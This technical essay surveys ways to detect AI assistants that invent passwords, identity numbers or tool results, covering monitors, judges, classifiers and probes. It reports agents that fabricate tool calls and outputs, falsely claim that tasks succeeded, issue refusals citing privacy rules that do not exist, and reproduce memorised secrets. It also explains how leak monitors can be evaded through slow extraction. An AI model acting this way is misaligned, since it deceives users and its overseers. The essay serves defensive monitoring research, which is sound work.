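Entropy within a string is a poor measure of how easy the string is to predict. Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 to generate a password in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different ones. The password `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` came up 18 times. Popular strength calculators rated it at about 100 bits, which implies around 2¹⁰⁰ guesses to find it. But an attacker who knew how often the model produced each password would try this one first and be right 36% of the time, so its surprise value is only −log₂ 0.36, or about 1.5 bits.

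Passwords from other models are similarly predictable. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with "v", and 41 of Gemini 3 Flash's 50 began with "K" or "k". *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025) also found that three older models, Dolly, LLaMa and Falcon, produced many weak passwords, probably because they repeated guessable patterns.

None of Claude's 50 passwords contained the same character twice. A random 16-character password drawn from the 94 printable keyboard symbols avoids repeats only about 26% of the time. If one character appears twice, the password's entropy is 3.88 bits per character, while Claude's most frequent password has the maximum, 4.00. The usual entropy test therefore gives the predictable password a slightly higher randomness score than a typical random one.

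A better test compares a string with what models tend to write. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, built one from Markov chains, which are tables of how often each character follows another. As GitGuardian explains, it trained some chains on passwords from a single model, some on those from a single provider, and one on the whole collection. For a string x₁x₂…xₙ, a chain of this kind gives an average surprise of:

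S = −(1/(n − 1)) × [log₂ P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ P(xₙ | xₙ₋₁)]

P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that x₂ follows x₁. A low S means that the string resembles the training passwords. In GitGuardian's *The bot fingerprint detecting LLM passwords*, the general chain's average S for model-written passwords was half that for random values or ordinary passwords. The specialised chains identified the right model in 55% of cases and the right provider in 65%.

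The company then ran the test on 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. The test flagged 28,000 of them, about 1 in 1,200, according to NHIMG's *LLM generated passwords are predictable and now detectable in the wild*. Nobody knows who or what wrote most of those passwords, so this result does not show how many of the flags were correct.

Irregular asked the models for new passwords, so their answers were not fabrications. A model that makes up a password after failing to look up the real one may well follow the same patterns, but these studies did not test that. If it does, a low surprise score would be a useful sign that the model had written the string itself.

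It would not show that the password is harmless, because an invented password can match a real one. Irregular found that coding agents put passwords of this kind into the configuration files of databases and other services, sometimes when the developer hadn't asked for one. Suppose the clinic's contractor set up its database last year with a password from Claude Opus 4.6. If the assistant now runs on the same model and invents a "database password" for the receptionist, it may write the real one. At the 36% rate in Irregular's test, the chance that both passwords would be `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` is 0.36 × 0.36, or about 13%. The real figure would depend on both prompts, but it would be far higher than for two random passwords.

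### Checksums

Many identifiers include a check digit, which issuers add so that software can catch typing errors. Payment cards use the Luhn check:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit is greater than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.

Suppose Ms Keller's country applies the same rule to the seven digits of its identity numbers. In KX-730441-8, the rule doubles 1, 4 and 3 to get 2, 8 and 6. Adding these to the other digits (8, 4, 0 and 7) gives 35, so the number is invalid and cannot belong to anyone. KX-730441-3 would give 30 and pass.

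For any choice of the other digits, exactly one final digit makes the total a multiple of 10, so a random 16-digit card number passes 1 time in 10. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stricter check. Software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from 10 to 35, and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1, so a random IBAN passes about 1 time in 97.

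A leak scanner uses these checks to reduce false alarms. If it ignores card numbers that fail the Luhn check, as the rules of Cai and colleagues require, it will miss nine out of ten randomly invented card numbers. Similarly, if the assistant gave the receptionist the invalid number KX-730441-8, a recogniser set to ignore invalid numbers would not report it.

An output monitor should treat a failed checksum as a reason to flag the value, because the value can't be a genuine identifier as written. The model has either invented it or garbled a real one, unless the payload contains the same faulty number. In that case, the model has copied it correctly and the error is in the clinic's records.

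A pass is much weaker evidence. Suppose a monitor finds 100 card numbers with no source in the evidence record, of which 50 are real numbers from the model's training data and 50 are random. All 50 real numbers and about five of the random ones pass the Luhn check, so 91% of those that pass are real. With IBANs, it would be 99%. These shares assume a 50–50 split and that the invented numbers are random, but a model that has seen many valid numbers might invent ones that pass more often.

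### Why leak monitors miss invented values

An exact-match list has the same weakness as the planted markers in the GAP benchmark, since an invented value can match it only by coincidence. Some leak monitors use a statistical comparison instead of an exact match, but they still need a real secret to compare with. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, describe one called Nimbus. It is meant for attacks that draw a secret out of an agent slowly, perhaps one character per turn. After each reply, a trained scoring model rates how well the reply fits the real secrets in the agent's context (a₀) and how well it fits 16 other contexts (a₁ to a₁₆). The leakage score for that turn, in bits, is:

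Î = log₂ 17 + log₂ [exp(a₀) / (exp(a₀) + exp(a₁) + … + exp(a₁₆))]

If the reply fits all 17 contexts equally well, the fraction is 1/17 and the score is 0. If it fits only the real context, the score approaches its maximum of log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. Nimbus adds up the scores over a conversation and blocks the reply when the total reaches a set budget. With the researchers' budget of 10 bits, blocking takes at least three turns.

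Chauhan and Revankar tested Nimbus on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with between four and eight attempts to extract part of a secret. Nimbus detected 90% of the attacks without blocking any harmless conversation. A safety classifier that judged each turn separately detected 12%, and a plain search for the secret detected none. They call these results preliminary. Most of the attacks Nimbus missed came early in conversations that ended before the total reached the budget.

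An invented password has no connection with the real one, so it should fit the real context no better than the others and score about 0 at every turn. After a failed lookup, the context may not contain a real password. Chauhan and Revankar did not test invented secrets, so this expected score is an inference from the formula.

The system also plants honeytokens, which are false credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to repeat. If one appears in a reply, the agent has almost certainly copied it from its context. An invented key would not match a honeytoken either. Honeytokens can also interfere with a grounding check, because the check would count a planted key in the agent's context as a source. A monitor that uses both methods should leave honeytokens out of the evidence record.

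Live verification conflicts most directly with the search for invented data. Some scanners try each key on the service that would have issued it and report only the ones that work. This is sensible for a security team with thousands of alerts and few people to replace keys. But an invented key nearly always fails, so such a scanner discards the cases that a fabrication monitor is meant to find.

### A guard for missing tools

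Pattern tests are more useful for detecting invented data when the monitor also knows whether a tool has returned anything. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) tested a guard of this kind on an assistant for engineers who 3D-print metal parts with a laser. The assistant, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5, calls a separate prediction model to estimate the size of the pool of molten metal and how much of it will spatter. None of these values is secret, but the assistant faces the same choice as the clinic's assistant when the tool it needs is missing.

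The researchers ran 145 prompts five times each, or 725 runs. With the tools connected, every spatter value and defect type they scored matched the tool's output. They then removed the tools but kept the system prompt, which told the model to use them for every quantitative answer. In 80.4% of runs, the model wrote a fabricated tool call as text. In most of these it stopped there, so the user would have seen only the code for a call that never ran. In 17.5% of all runs it also made up the tool's result, in one case with a confidence interval. It never told the user that it had no access to the tools.

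A tool-call monitor would have nothing to check in these runs, but the guard checks the answer. If no tool has returned a usable result in the current turn, the guard blocks any answer that contains tool-call markup or a value in the prediction model's format, such as a melt-pool depth in micrometres.

The guard blocked 620 of the 755 answers, including all 612 that contained a fabricated call. It blocked none of 29 legitimate answers that needed no tool. Even if those 29 answers were independent, a false-alarm rate of up to about 10% would be consistent with that result. A stricter version, which also blocked answers containing phrases such as "the model predicts", stopped 662 answers but also blocked two of the 29 legitimate ones.

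These results depended heavily on the system prompt. With a neutral prompt that gave the language model only its role, the fabricated calls disappeared. The language model still answered 90% of 505 requests for a prediction model's outputs with numbers, recommended settings or verdicts on defects, and it never mentioned that no prediction model was available. The original guard blocked only 12% of the answers under this prompt, because most lacked the markup and units it searched for.

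Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani then added rules against any stated value for spatter or similar outcomes and any recommended setting, unless the answer stated that no model was available. With these rules, the guard caught 62% of unsupported answers under the neutral prompt, up from 14%, with no new false alarms among the 29 legitimate answers. The researchers wrote the rules after running the neutral-prompt test, so the guard might do worse on new answers.

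Another test used a prompt that told the model to say when no tool was available and not to invent outputs. With this prompt, 80% of answers acknowledged the missing tool, but 70% gave estimates anyway. Another 16% gave a substantive answer without acknowledging it, and the expanded guard caught only 11% of those. Most were verdicts in words, such as whether a setting would cause a defect. A rule against such verdicts would have blocked 17 of the 29 legitimate answers.

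The clinic could use a similar guard to block any identity number or blood reading when the lookup returns nothing. The guard should work better for identity numbers than for predictions about molten metal, because identity numbers have a fixed format. It would not catch "Her blood results are normal", which contains no number.

The clinic would also have to define a usable result carefully. The guard in the study ignores tool errors, but Ms Keller's empty payload arrived with a success status, so a guard that checked only the status would let the invented number through. The number would also get through if the payload contained a real blood result but no identity number, because one usable result switches the guard off for the whole turn.

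The metal-printing assistant shows that this gap matters. When users asked for settings outside the prediction model's range, the tool adjusted them and reported the values it had used, but not the full range. In 8 of 50 such runs, the assistant invented a range. The guard would not have acted, because the tool had returned a result. After the researchers added the true range to the tool's output, all 50 answers stated it correctly.

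### Treating an unsupported secret as possibly real

A string with no source in the evidence record may still be real, because the model may have memorised it. Public code contains many secrets that models could learn. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million secrets leaked in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. This count does not measure how often models repeat such secrets, but the chatbot that gave out real mobile numbers from its training data shows that a model can reproduce a private string it has seen only once.

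Pattern and validity tests cannot reliably distinguish real secrets from invented ones. A memorised key and an invented one can have the same prefix, length and entropy, and a checksum can rule out only some invented keys. A monitor should therefore treat an unsupported secret as possibly real until someone has checked it. It should withhold the string from the user and mask it in its own logs and alerts to avoid leaking it there.

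The obvious way to check a password is to try it, but this can be illegal. Laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibit accessing a computer system without authorisation, even to test a password. If the clinic's technician tried an unsupported password on an outside supplier's system and it worked, the technician would have entered someone else's account. Repeated failed attempts could lock out the rightful user.

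A failed attempt to use a key also doesn't prove that the model invented it. A real key may fail because its owner has cancelled it, because it works only from certain networks, or because the technician tried it on the wrong service.

For identity numbers, the problem is privacy. Sending KX-730441-8 to an outside lookup service would disclose what may be a stranger's number, and perhaps also that a clinic is interested in that person. Under EU data protection law, an identity number is personal data, and health data such as a blood result has stricter protection. The clinic would need a legal basis for the search, and wanting to check whether its assistant had made a mistake may not be enough.

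Safer checks are often available. The monitor can run the checksum on the clinic's own computer without sending the number anywhere. It can also compare the number with the clinic's patient list and return only "match" or "no match", so nobody opens another patient's file. A match calls for an urgent investigation because the assistant may have exposed a real patient. If there is no match, the number could still belong to someone outside the clinic. If 60 million people hold identity numbers and the clinic has 8,000 patients, its list covers only about 1 in 7,500 of them.

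The clinic can search its own credential inventory for the key or password. If it finds a match, it should replace that credential without first testing whether it still works. If the string appears to belong to another organisation, the clinic can report it to that organisation's security contact, since the issuer can look up its own keys without unauthorised access. Meanwhile, the receptionist only needs to know that the assistant has no reliable source for the value.

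## How far can a language model be trusted to judge the text?

A language model can be a useful judge when it receives the evidence behind an answer and a narrow question about it. When researchers asked models the broader question of whether an answer was fabricated or a task was complete, the models rejected good answers almost as often as bad ones, or did little better than chance. Classifiers trained to compare text with evidence do better, as do probes of a model's internal activity, but the published figures for both come from material other than private records.

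### What code cannot settle

A grounding check compares values, and many false statements about a person contain none. Suppose the clinic's lookup returns Ms Keller's latest haemoglobin reading, 108 g/L, and a list of three cancelled appointments. The assistant might write:

- "Her blood results are normal." This paraphrases the record and gets it wrong, because the reading is low.
- "She often misses appointments." This is a narrative claim about her, and it is unfair if the clinic cancelled all three.
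- "Privacy rules prevent me from giving you her identity number." This is an unfaithful refusal if the clinic has no such rule.

Code can search for phrases such as "privacy rules", but it cannot tell whether a rule the answer cites exists. Sethi and colleagues also note that keyword detectors can miss policy-like wording that their developers did not foresee. Developers therefore often use a judge, a second language model that grades the answer.

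### A judge that vetoed good answers

The early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor used only a language model to judge whether the final answer was fabricated. It issued 118 vetoes, 46 against wrong answers and 39 against correct ones. The other 33 were presumably against honest reports of failure.

The judge probably did better than chance. If those runs had the same mix of outcomes as the later runs without a monitor, 118 random vetoes would have hit about 20 fabrications and 54 correct answers. But most of the judge's vetoes were still wrong, so it is a poor basis for blocking text.

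Kaynar and colleagues attribute the failure to the model judging correctness it could not verify. In the later version, the model checks only whether the answer has drifted from the user's question. The new prompt states that code has already checked the numbers, and instructs the model not to judge fabrication or arithmetic and never to veto an honest report of missing data.

### What agreement between judges means

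Researchers often measure a judge by how often it agrees with another judge or with a person. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two judges read 100 of the clinic assistant's answers and each flags 10 as fabricated, but only five answers are flagged by both. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither flagged, so pₒ = 0.90. Two judges who each flagged 10% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers, so pₑ = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

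Kaynar and colleagues had two Claude models sort 216 runs into categories of behaviour, such as retry loops, drift and fabrication. The models chose the same category in 67% of runs (κ = 0.58). They agreed in 94% of runs (κ = 0.91) when they instead compared each final answer with the correct one and graded it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. The second task changed both the categories and the evidence, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correct answers alone helped. Both judges are Anthropic models and may make the same mistakes. A monitor at the clinic would not have the correct answer.

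People can agree with each other and still be wrong. In Gurram's *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, three people labelled 100 agent runs as correct or incorrect, and their agreement, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was 0.88. They saw only a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and not what the tools should have returned. Gurram also wrote a validator, a program that checks the agent's calls and values against the tools' true output. The validator's result differed from the majority label on 18 of the 85 runs it could score. When Gurram checked these 18 against the true output, the validator was right in 16 and the other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result.

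Language-model judges that saw the same descriptions agreed with the people at kappas from 0.21 to 0.72, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. They also missed most of the damage from a wrong tool argument. When Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first call, the share of wrong answers rose by 22 percentage points as measured by the validator, but by 2.5 points as measured by a majority vote of three judges.

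### What a judge needs to see

Sethi and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, much better evidence: the user's question, the payload, the agent's response and the tool's declaration, which states what the tool can look up. They asked a person to label 30 responses using the same material. On questions within the tool's declared scope, the judge and the person agreed 94.4% of the time (κ = 0.89), and the judge found all 10 fabrications in the sample.

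The sample is very small. With at most 30 responses, 94.4% agreement must be 17 out of 18, so one more disagreement would have lowered it to 89%. The judge found 10 out of 10 fabrications, which is consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 70%. The judge also comes from the same family as the model that wrote most of the responses, and judges tend to rate text more highly when it resembles their own.

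When requests fell outside the tool's declared scope, the judge labelled 10 responses as unfaithful refusals, and the person confirmed none of them. In these cases the agent had truthfully said that its tool did not cover the request. Sethi and colleagues explain that a judge can't recognise such a refusal as true without the tool's declaration, but they also say that their judge received the declaration. If the judge had it when it made these 10 errors, supplying the right evidence was not enough. Sethi and colleagues also tried to check the labels with another model, but abandoned the attempt because that model never used the unfaithful-refusal label.

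A judge at the clinic would need different evidence for different statements:

| The assistant's statement | Evidence the judge needs |
|---|---|
| "Her blood results are normal." | The payload and the normal range for haemoglobin |
| "She often misses appointments." | Her full appointment history, including who cancelled |
| "My lookup doesn't hold identity numbers." | The tool's declaration |
| "Privacy rules prevent me from giving you her number." | The clinic's instructions and its actual privacy rules |
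| "I have booked her a blood test." | The tool calls and their results |

The prompt must also state what counts as a failure. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two criteria that prompts often confuse. For an answer a and a reference text R:

- y_faith(a, R) = 1 if R fails to support at least one claim in a.
- y_fact(a, R) = 1 if R contradicts at least one claim in a, or if a contains an untrue specific claim, such as a wrong date or name.

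Checking an answer for factual errors and checking whether a reference supports it can give different results when the answer adds something true that the reference does not mention. The researchers compared the verdicts of seven judges with human labels of factual errors in 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. Most judges agreed better with the human labels when the prompt asked about factual errors than when it asked about support. When asked about support, they tended to flag correct answers that went beyond the short reference. The judges included newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but a more capable judge did not necessarily have a smaller bias.

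The clinic needs the support criterion. If the assistant recalls Ms Keller's real identity number from its training data after an empty lookup, y_fact is 0 but y_faith is 1, and a monitor should stop the number. A judge is also more likely to answer "Does the payload contain this number?" correctly than "Is this number right?", because it can see the payload. Valjakka and colleagues found that the wording matters, but they did not test how accurately judges detect missing support, so their results do not show how well the payload question would work here.

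### Confident claims of success

Sethi and colleagues justify using a status line written by the agent itself partly on the grounds that no judge configuration yet exceeds an AUROC of 0.65 at detecting falsely claimed success. They take this result from Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a judge gives two fabricated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The fabricated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

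Advani studied agents that say they have finished a task when they have not. For example, an airline agent tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no refund. The main data came from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which a program checks the final state of the database. Among 9,876 runs by eight families of models, Advani found 616 false claims of success.

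Five models then judged a sample of these runs under five prompts. Some prompts gave the judge the full conversation, some removed the agent's closing message, and one gave it a list of criteria to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best AUROC, 0.640, with the closing message removed. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, which even the agent had not seen. The claim in Sethi and colleagues' paper is therefore accurate for this test. All five judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so the claim doesn't cover every judge, and it concerns claims about completed tasks, not invented values.

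Advani attributes the failure to confident language. The judges rated runs with phrases such as "successfully updated" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Their ratings scored between 0.18 and 0.30 at separating false claims from honest failures, well below chance. This is unsurprising, because the judges were asked whether the agent had completed the task, and an agent that admits failure plainly has not. That question is therefore wrong for a fabrication monitor. At the clinic, a monitor using it would rate "The lookup returned no data" as more suspicious than a confident invented number.

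Advani got better results with much simpler classifiers, which use the frequency of words and word pairs. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. Because Advani had found the false claims partly by searching for typical phrases, the classifiers might have learned those phrases. This is less likely because hiding the 30 most important ones lowered the AUROC by only 0.001 in an easier test.

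Advani also reports that, when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false claims and the best judge caught 13%. That comparison exaggerates the difference. The published precision figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of the classifier's test data but almost half of the judge's. A perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could therefore have caught only about 21% of the false claims. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the proportion of false claims, and it was 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge.

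The classifier would still need training on examples from the field where it will be used. Its AUROC fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field raised the AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83.

On AppWorld, another set of tasks, a classifier that read only the sequence of tool calls reached 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54. Many of the agents that falsely claimed success had read data without changing any. This clue would not help with Ms Keller's identity number, because a genuine lookup doesn't change any data either.

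### When abstention looks like accuracy

Claims about whole monitors need the same care. The first two versions of *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* claimed that a monitor reduced hallucination on every model that called tools. Gurram withdrew the claim after reanalysing the runs.

The monitor uses fixed rules. It withholds the answer if the agent gets a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that does not appear in any tool output. In Gurram's test on 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5% of answers, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

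Most of that drop would have occurred with any rule that withheld as many answers, because a withheld answer cannot count as wrong. If a share e of answers are wrong and a monitor withholds a share a of them at random, the share of tasks with a wrong answer becomes:

e × (1 − a) = 55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%

Only about four of the 23 percentage points therefore came from choosing the right answers to withhold. Of the answers withheld after repeated tool errors, 85% were wrong, compared with only 24% of those withheld for an unsupported number. The unsupported-number rule did worse partly because it mistook list numbering and parts of dates for unsupported values.

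Even the four points depended on unreliable labels. The original labels came from a crude text match, and a language-model judge gave similar results. Gurram also scored the 475 tasks that the validator could check. The monitor had withheld answers to 186 of them. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 wrong, fewer than the 130 expected if answers had been withheld at random. The agent answered 144 of the 475 tasks correctly without the monitor, but only 41 with it. Some of this difference is chance, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini differed on about 15% of labels, but these results give no evidence that the monitor could pick out wrong answers.

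The clinic's monitor could stop every fabricated identity number by withholding every answer. To show that it can recognise fabrication, a monitor has to catch more fabrications than it would by withholding the same share of answers at random.

### Classifiers trained to compare text with evidence

A grounding classifier is trained on many examples of supported and unsupported text, whereas a general-purpose judge has to work out the task from a prompt. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, a small classifier with about two billion parameters. It reads the user's request, the evidence and the answer, and marks the exact words that the evidence does not support.

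To create examples, the researchers started with correct answers and had another language model change a few words, such as a method name, a count or a version number, so they knew exactly which characters were false. They built 74,285 examples from program code, the output of developers' tools, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia, and added two existing collections. About half of the new examples contained an error.

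They measured the classifier's precision (P) and recall (Q) in characters and combined them into one score:

F1 = 2PQ / (P + Q)

The classifier LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B scored 0.689 on the full test set and 0.60 on code, where the best large general-purpose judge scored 0.22. But the classifier was trained on thousands of edits similar to those in the test set, while the judges had no such training. Its advantage may be smaller on errors that an agent makes by itself.

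F1 falls when the classifier marks too much text as well as when it misses errors, so an F1 of 0.69 doesn't mean that it misses 31% of errors. If the assistant invents the 11 characters of KX-730441-8 and the classifier marks 22 characters that include all of them, precision (P) is 50%, recall (Q) is 100% and F1 is 0.67, even though the monitor has found the number. The clinic would care more about how often the classifier marks any part of an invented identifier.

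Marking exact words shows where a fabrication is, which a single score for the whole answer cannot do. *GSAR* (2026) describes one single-score tool, RAGAS, which splits an answer into statements and uses a language model to calculate the share that the evidence supports. An answer with nine supported statements and one invented identity number would score 0.9.

LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer, so the clinic could use it with any assistant. Kovács and colleagues' data includes invented identifiers in code, but not passwords, account numbers or patient records.

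### Reading the model's internal activity

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. These can contain signs that the model is making something up, even when the wording sounds confident.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. For each token i, the probe calculates:

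pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at one layer of the model, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. A name or number usually consists of several tokens, and its score is the highest among them. The calculation adds almost no computation, so a monitor can raise an alarm before the model finishes its sentence.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, this simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. A version that also trained small additions to the model's layers reached 0.90, but such additions can change what the model writes. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine names, dates and similar details, the simple probe caught 65% of the invented ones and the other version caught 72%. Results were similar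 on medical questions excluded from training. The researchers consider this too unreliable for deployment because substantially reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

Probes read a model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide. A monitor can instead run the finished text through an open model and read that model's activations. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text from other models, the AUROC usually changed by only 0.02 to 0.04.

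*AgentDecept* (2026) applies the same approach to tool-using agents. The researchers replayed runs by Gemini through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained a probe to detect falsification. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but with the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. If the clinic's assistant gave 1,000 answers, 15 of them invented, and the same rates applied, the 2% setting would catch eight or nine of the invented answers and raise about 20 false alarms. The 1% setting would catch about three and raise about 10 false alarms.

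Other methods also have trouble setting the threshold. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) covers models that pass each token through a few of many specialised parts. The best classifier for one such model, Gemma-4-26B, had an average token-level F1 of 0.69 across five sets of questions. Another classifier scored zero on one set because its threshold did not transfer to that set.

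| Detector | Access it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B (Kovács and colleagues) | Request, evidence and answer | F1 of 0.69 by character |
| Entity probes (Obeso and colleagues) | Activations of the original model or of an open model that rereads the text | Caught 65–72% of invented details at 10% false alarms |
| *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), a monitor that runs during generation | Activations of the original model | Precision of 71.8% and recall of 68.4% by token |
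| Falsification probe (*AgentDecept*) | Activations of an open model that replays the run | Caught 56.8% of runs at 2% false alarms |

None of these figures covers passwords, account numbers or patient identifiers, and the entity probes may be especially hard to adapt to them. Obeso and colleagues labelled their training data by having Claude search the web for each name or date, and counted anything without enough evidence as invented. A web search would seldom confirm a patient's real identity number, so this method would label genuine private data as invented.

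Obeso and colleagues also designed the probes to detect conflicts with general knowledge, not with a supplied document. If the lookup returns another patient's haemoglobin result instead of Ms Keller's and the assistant copies it, the model has invented nothing, and its activations may give no sign of the error.

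## Can the agent be made to report that it has no data?

In tests by Sethi and colleagues, a short instruction to declare whether a lookup had worked cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. Such instructions help much less when a tool returns incomplete data, because the agent does not detect that anything is missing. Developers can also have the software around the model turn an empty payload into an explicit error, or copy values into the answer so that the model never generates them.

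### A status line before the answer

The instruction tells the model to begin its response with one line, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and to put its answer on the next line. The model must write FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value for the question. The instruction lists what this covers: errors, empty results, nulls, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. At the clinic, an honest response would look like this:

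```
retrieval_status: FAILED
The lookup returned no data, so I can't give you either value.
```

Sethi and colleagues tried five instructions on eight of their 16 fictional office systems, then ran the best one once on the other eight. They added it to their deployment prompt without removing anything. The table compares this instruction with two that only asked the model to check the payload, using the same 688 questions.

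| Change to the prompt | Dishonest answers | Answers improved | Answers worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.10% | | |
| Status line added | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |
| Instruction to rely on the tool replaced by one to check its output | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |
| Instruction to check the output added | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |

According to the researchers, an ordinary prompt tells the model to answer and offers no alternative, so the instruction still applies when the model checks the payload and finds it useless. The status line gives the model another option. Usman's test with forms fits this explanation, since GPT-5.5 stopped inventing reactions when every field accepted "insufficient evidence".

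The comparison doesn't prove this, however, because the status-line instruction also describes several of the benchmark's failure types and makes the model commit to a status before it writes a value. Either feature could account for some of the improvement.

The same text also worked when Sethi and colleagues added it to the system prompts of three agent frameworks, though less well.

| Framework | Dishonest answers before | Dishonest answers after |
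|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (eight held-out systems only) | 28.29% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

The remaining rates are four to seven times as high as with the researchers' own prompt, so a developer who adopts the line should measure its effect with the prompt the agent will use.

### Using the line as a detector

A program can find the status line with a simple text search. Of the responses marked FAILED, the judge labelled 99.69% to 99.89% as honest reports across four sets of results. Of the responses that omitted the line, 45.8% to 49.1% contained a fabrication, so a missing line was a strong warning.

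A missing line would be a weaker warning at the clinic than in the benchmark, where every lookup failed. Suppose 2% of the clinic's lookups fail and the assistant omits the line in 1% of its responses, whatever the lookup returned. Then 98% of the responses without a line would follow a successful lookup. Because the benchmark has no successful lookups, it cannot measure how often a model would omit the line after receiving good data, or how often it would write FAILED and so withhold a correct result from the receptionist.

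The line is also the model's report about itself. Sethi and colleagues saw responses with a correct FAILED line above a false explanation, so a monitor still has to read the rest of the response. The clinic's assistant, for example, might write FAILED and then attribute the failure to a privacy rule that does not exist.

An OK line gives even less assurance, because a model that mistakes a garbled value for a real one will presumably write OK and pass the value on. A single line also cannot describe a mixed result. If the lookup returns Ms Keller's haemoglobin but not her identity number, neither word is right. The clinic could ask for one line per value, but the benchmark does not test this because each of its questions asked for only one value.

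The evidence for the status line comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, working with simulated tools. The three other models in the study received only an instruction to check the payload, which reduced fabrication in all three, though the effect was statistically significant in only two. The word FAILED at the top of the responses may also have influenced the judge that labelled them.

### A plain instruction to be honest

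Kaynar and colleagues tried a simpler instruction on their longer tasks, telling the agent to report unavailable data and never make up a value that no tool had returned. The effect depended on the fault, but overall, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, while correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 44.9%.

| Fault | Fabricated without the instruction | Fabricated with it |
|---|---|---|
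| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial data | 38% | 40% |

An agent can follow an instruction not to invent figures when it detects that a call has failed, but an agent with partial data may judge that it is already following the instruction. The agent that added up half the revenue rows used only figures from a tool, so the instruction gave it no reason to stop.

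The status line would probably have the same weakness. The truncated payloads in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark visibly lacked the requested value, but an assistant that received only six of Ms Keller's twelve readings would have no obvious reason to write FAILED.

The status line removed 94% of dishonest answers and the honesty instruction removed only 21% of fabrications, but these figures do not show which wording is better. Kaynar and colleagues used different models on harder tasks. They also counted arithmetic mistakes as fabrication, and an instruction to be honest can't prevent such mistakes.

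### When safety language supplies an excuse

Some instructions make agents' reports less honest. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Aarushi Singh (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models 30 routine office requests and 12 simulated tools. Every tool reported success but returned an empty list, a null, an unfamiliar error code or a fragment of a record. With a neutral system prompt, 1 of 396 valid runs (0.25%) ended in an unfaithful refusal.

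Singh then added safety language instructing the models to put privacy and data security first and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information. Unfaithful refusals rose to 15 of 380 runs (3.95%). A person labelled all 16 refusals without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 15.

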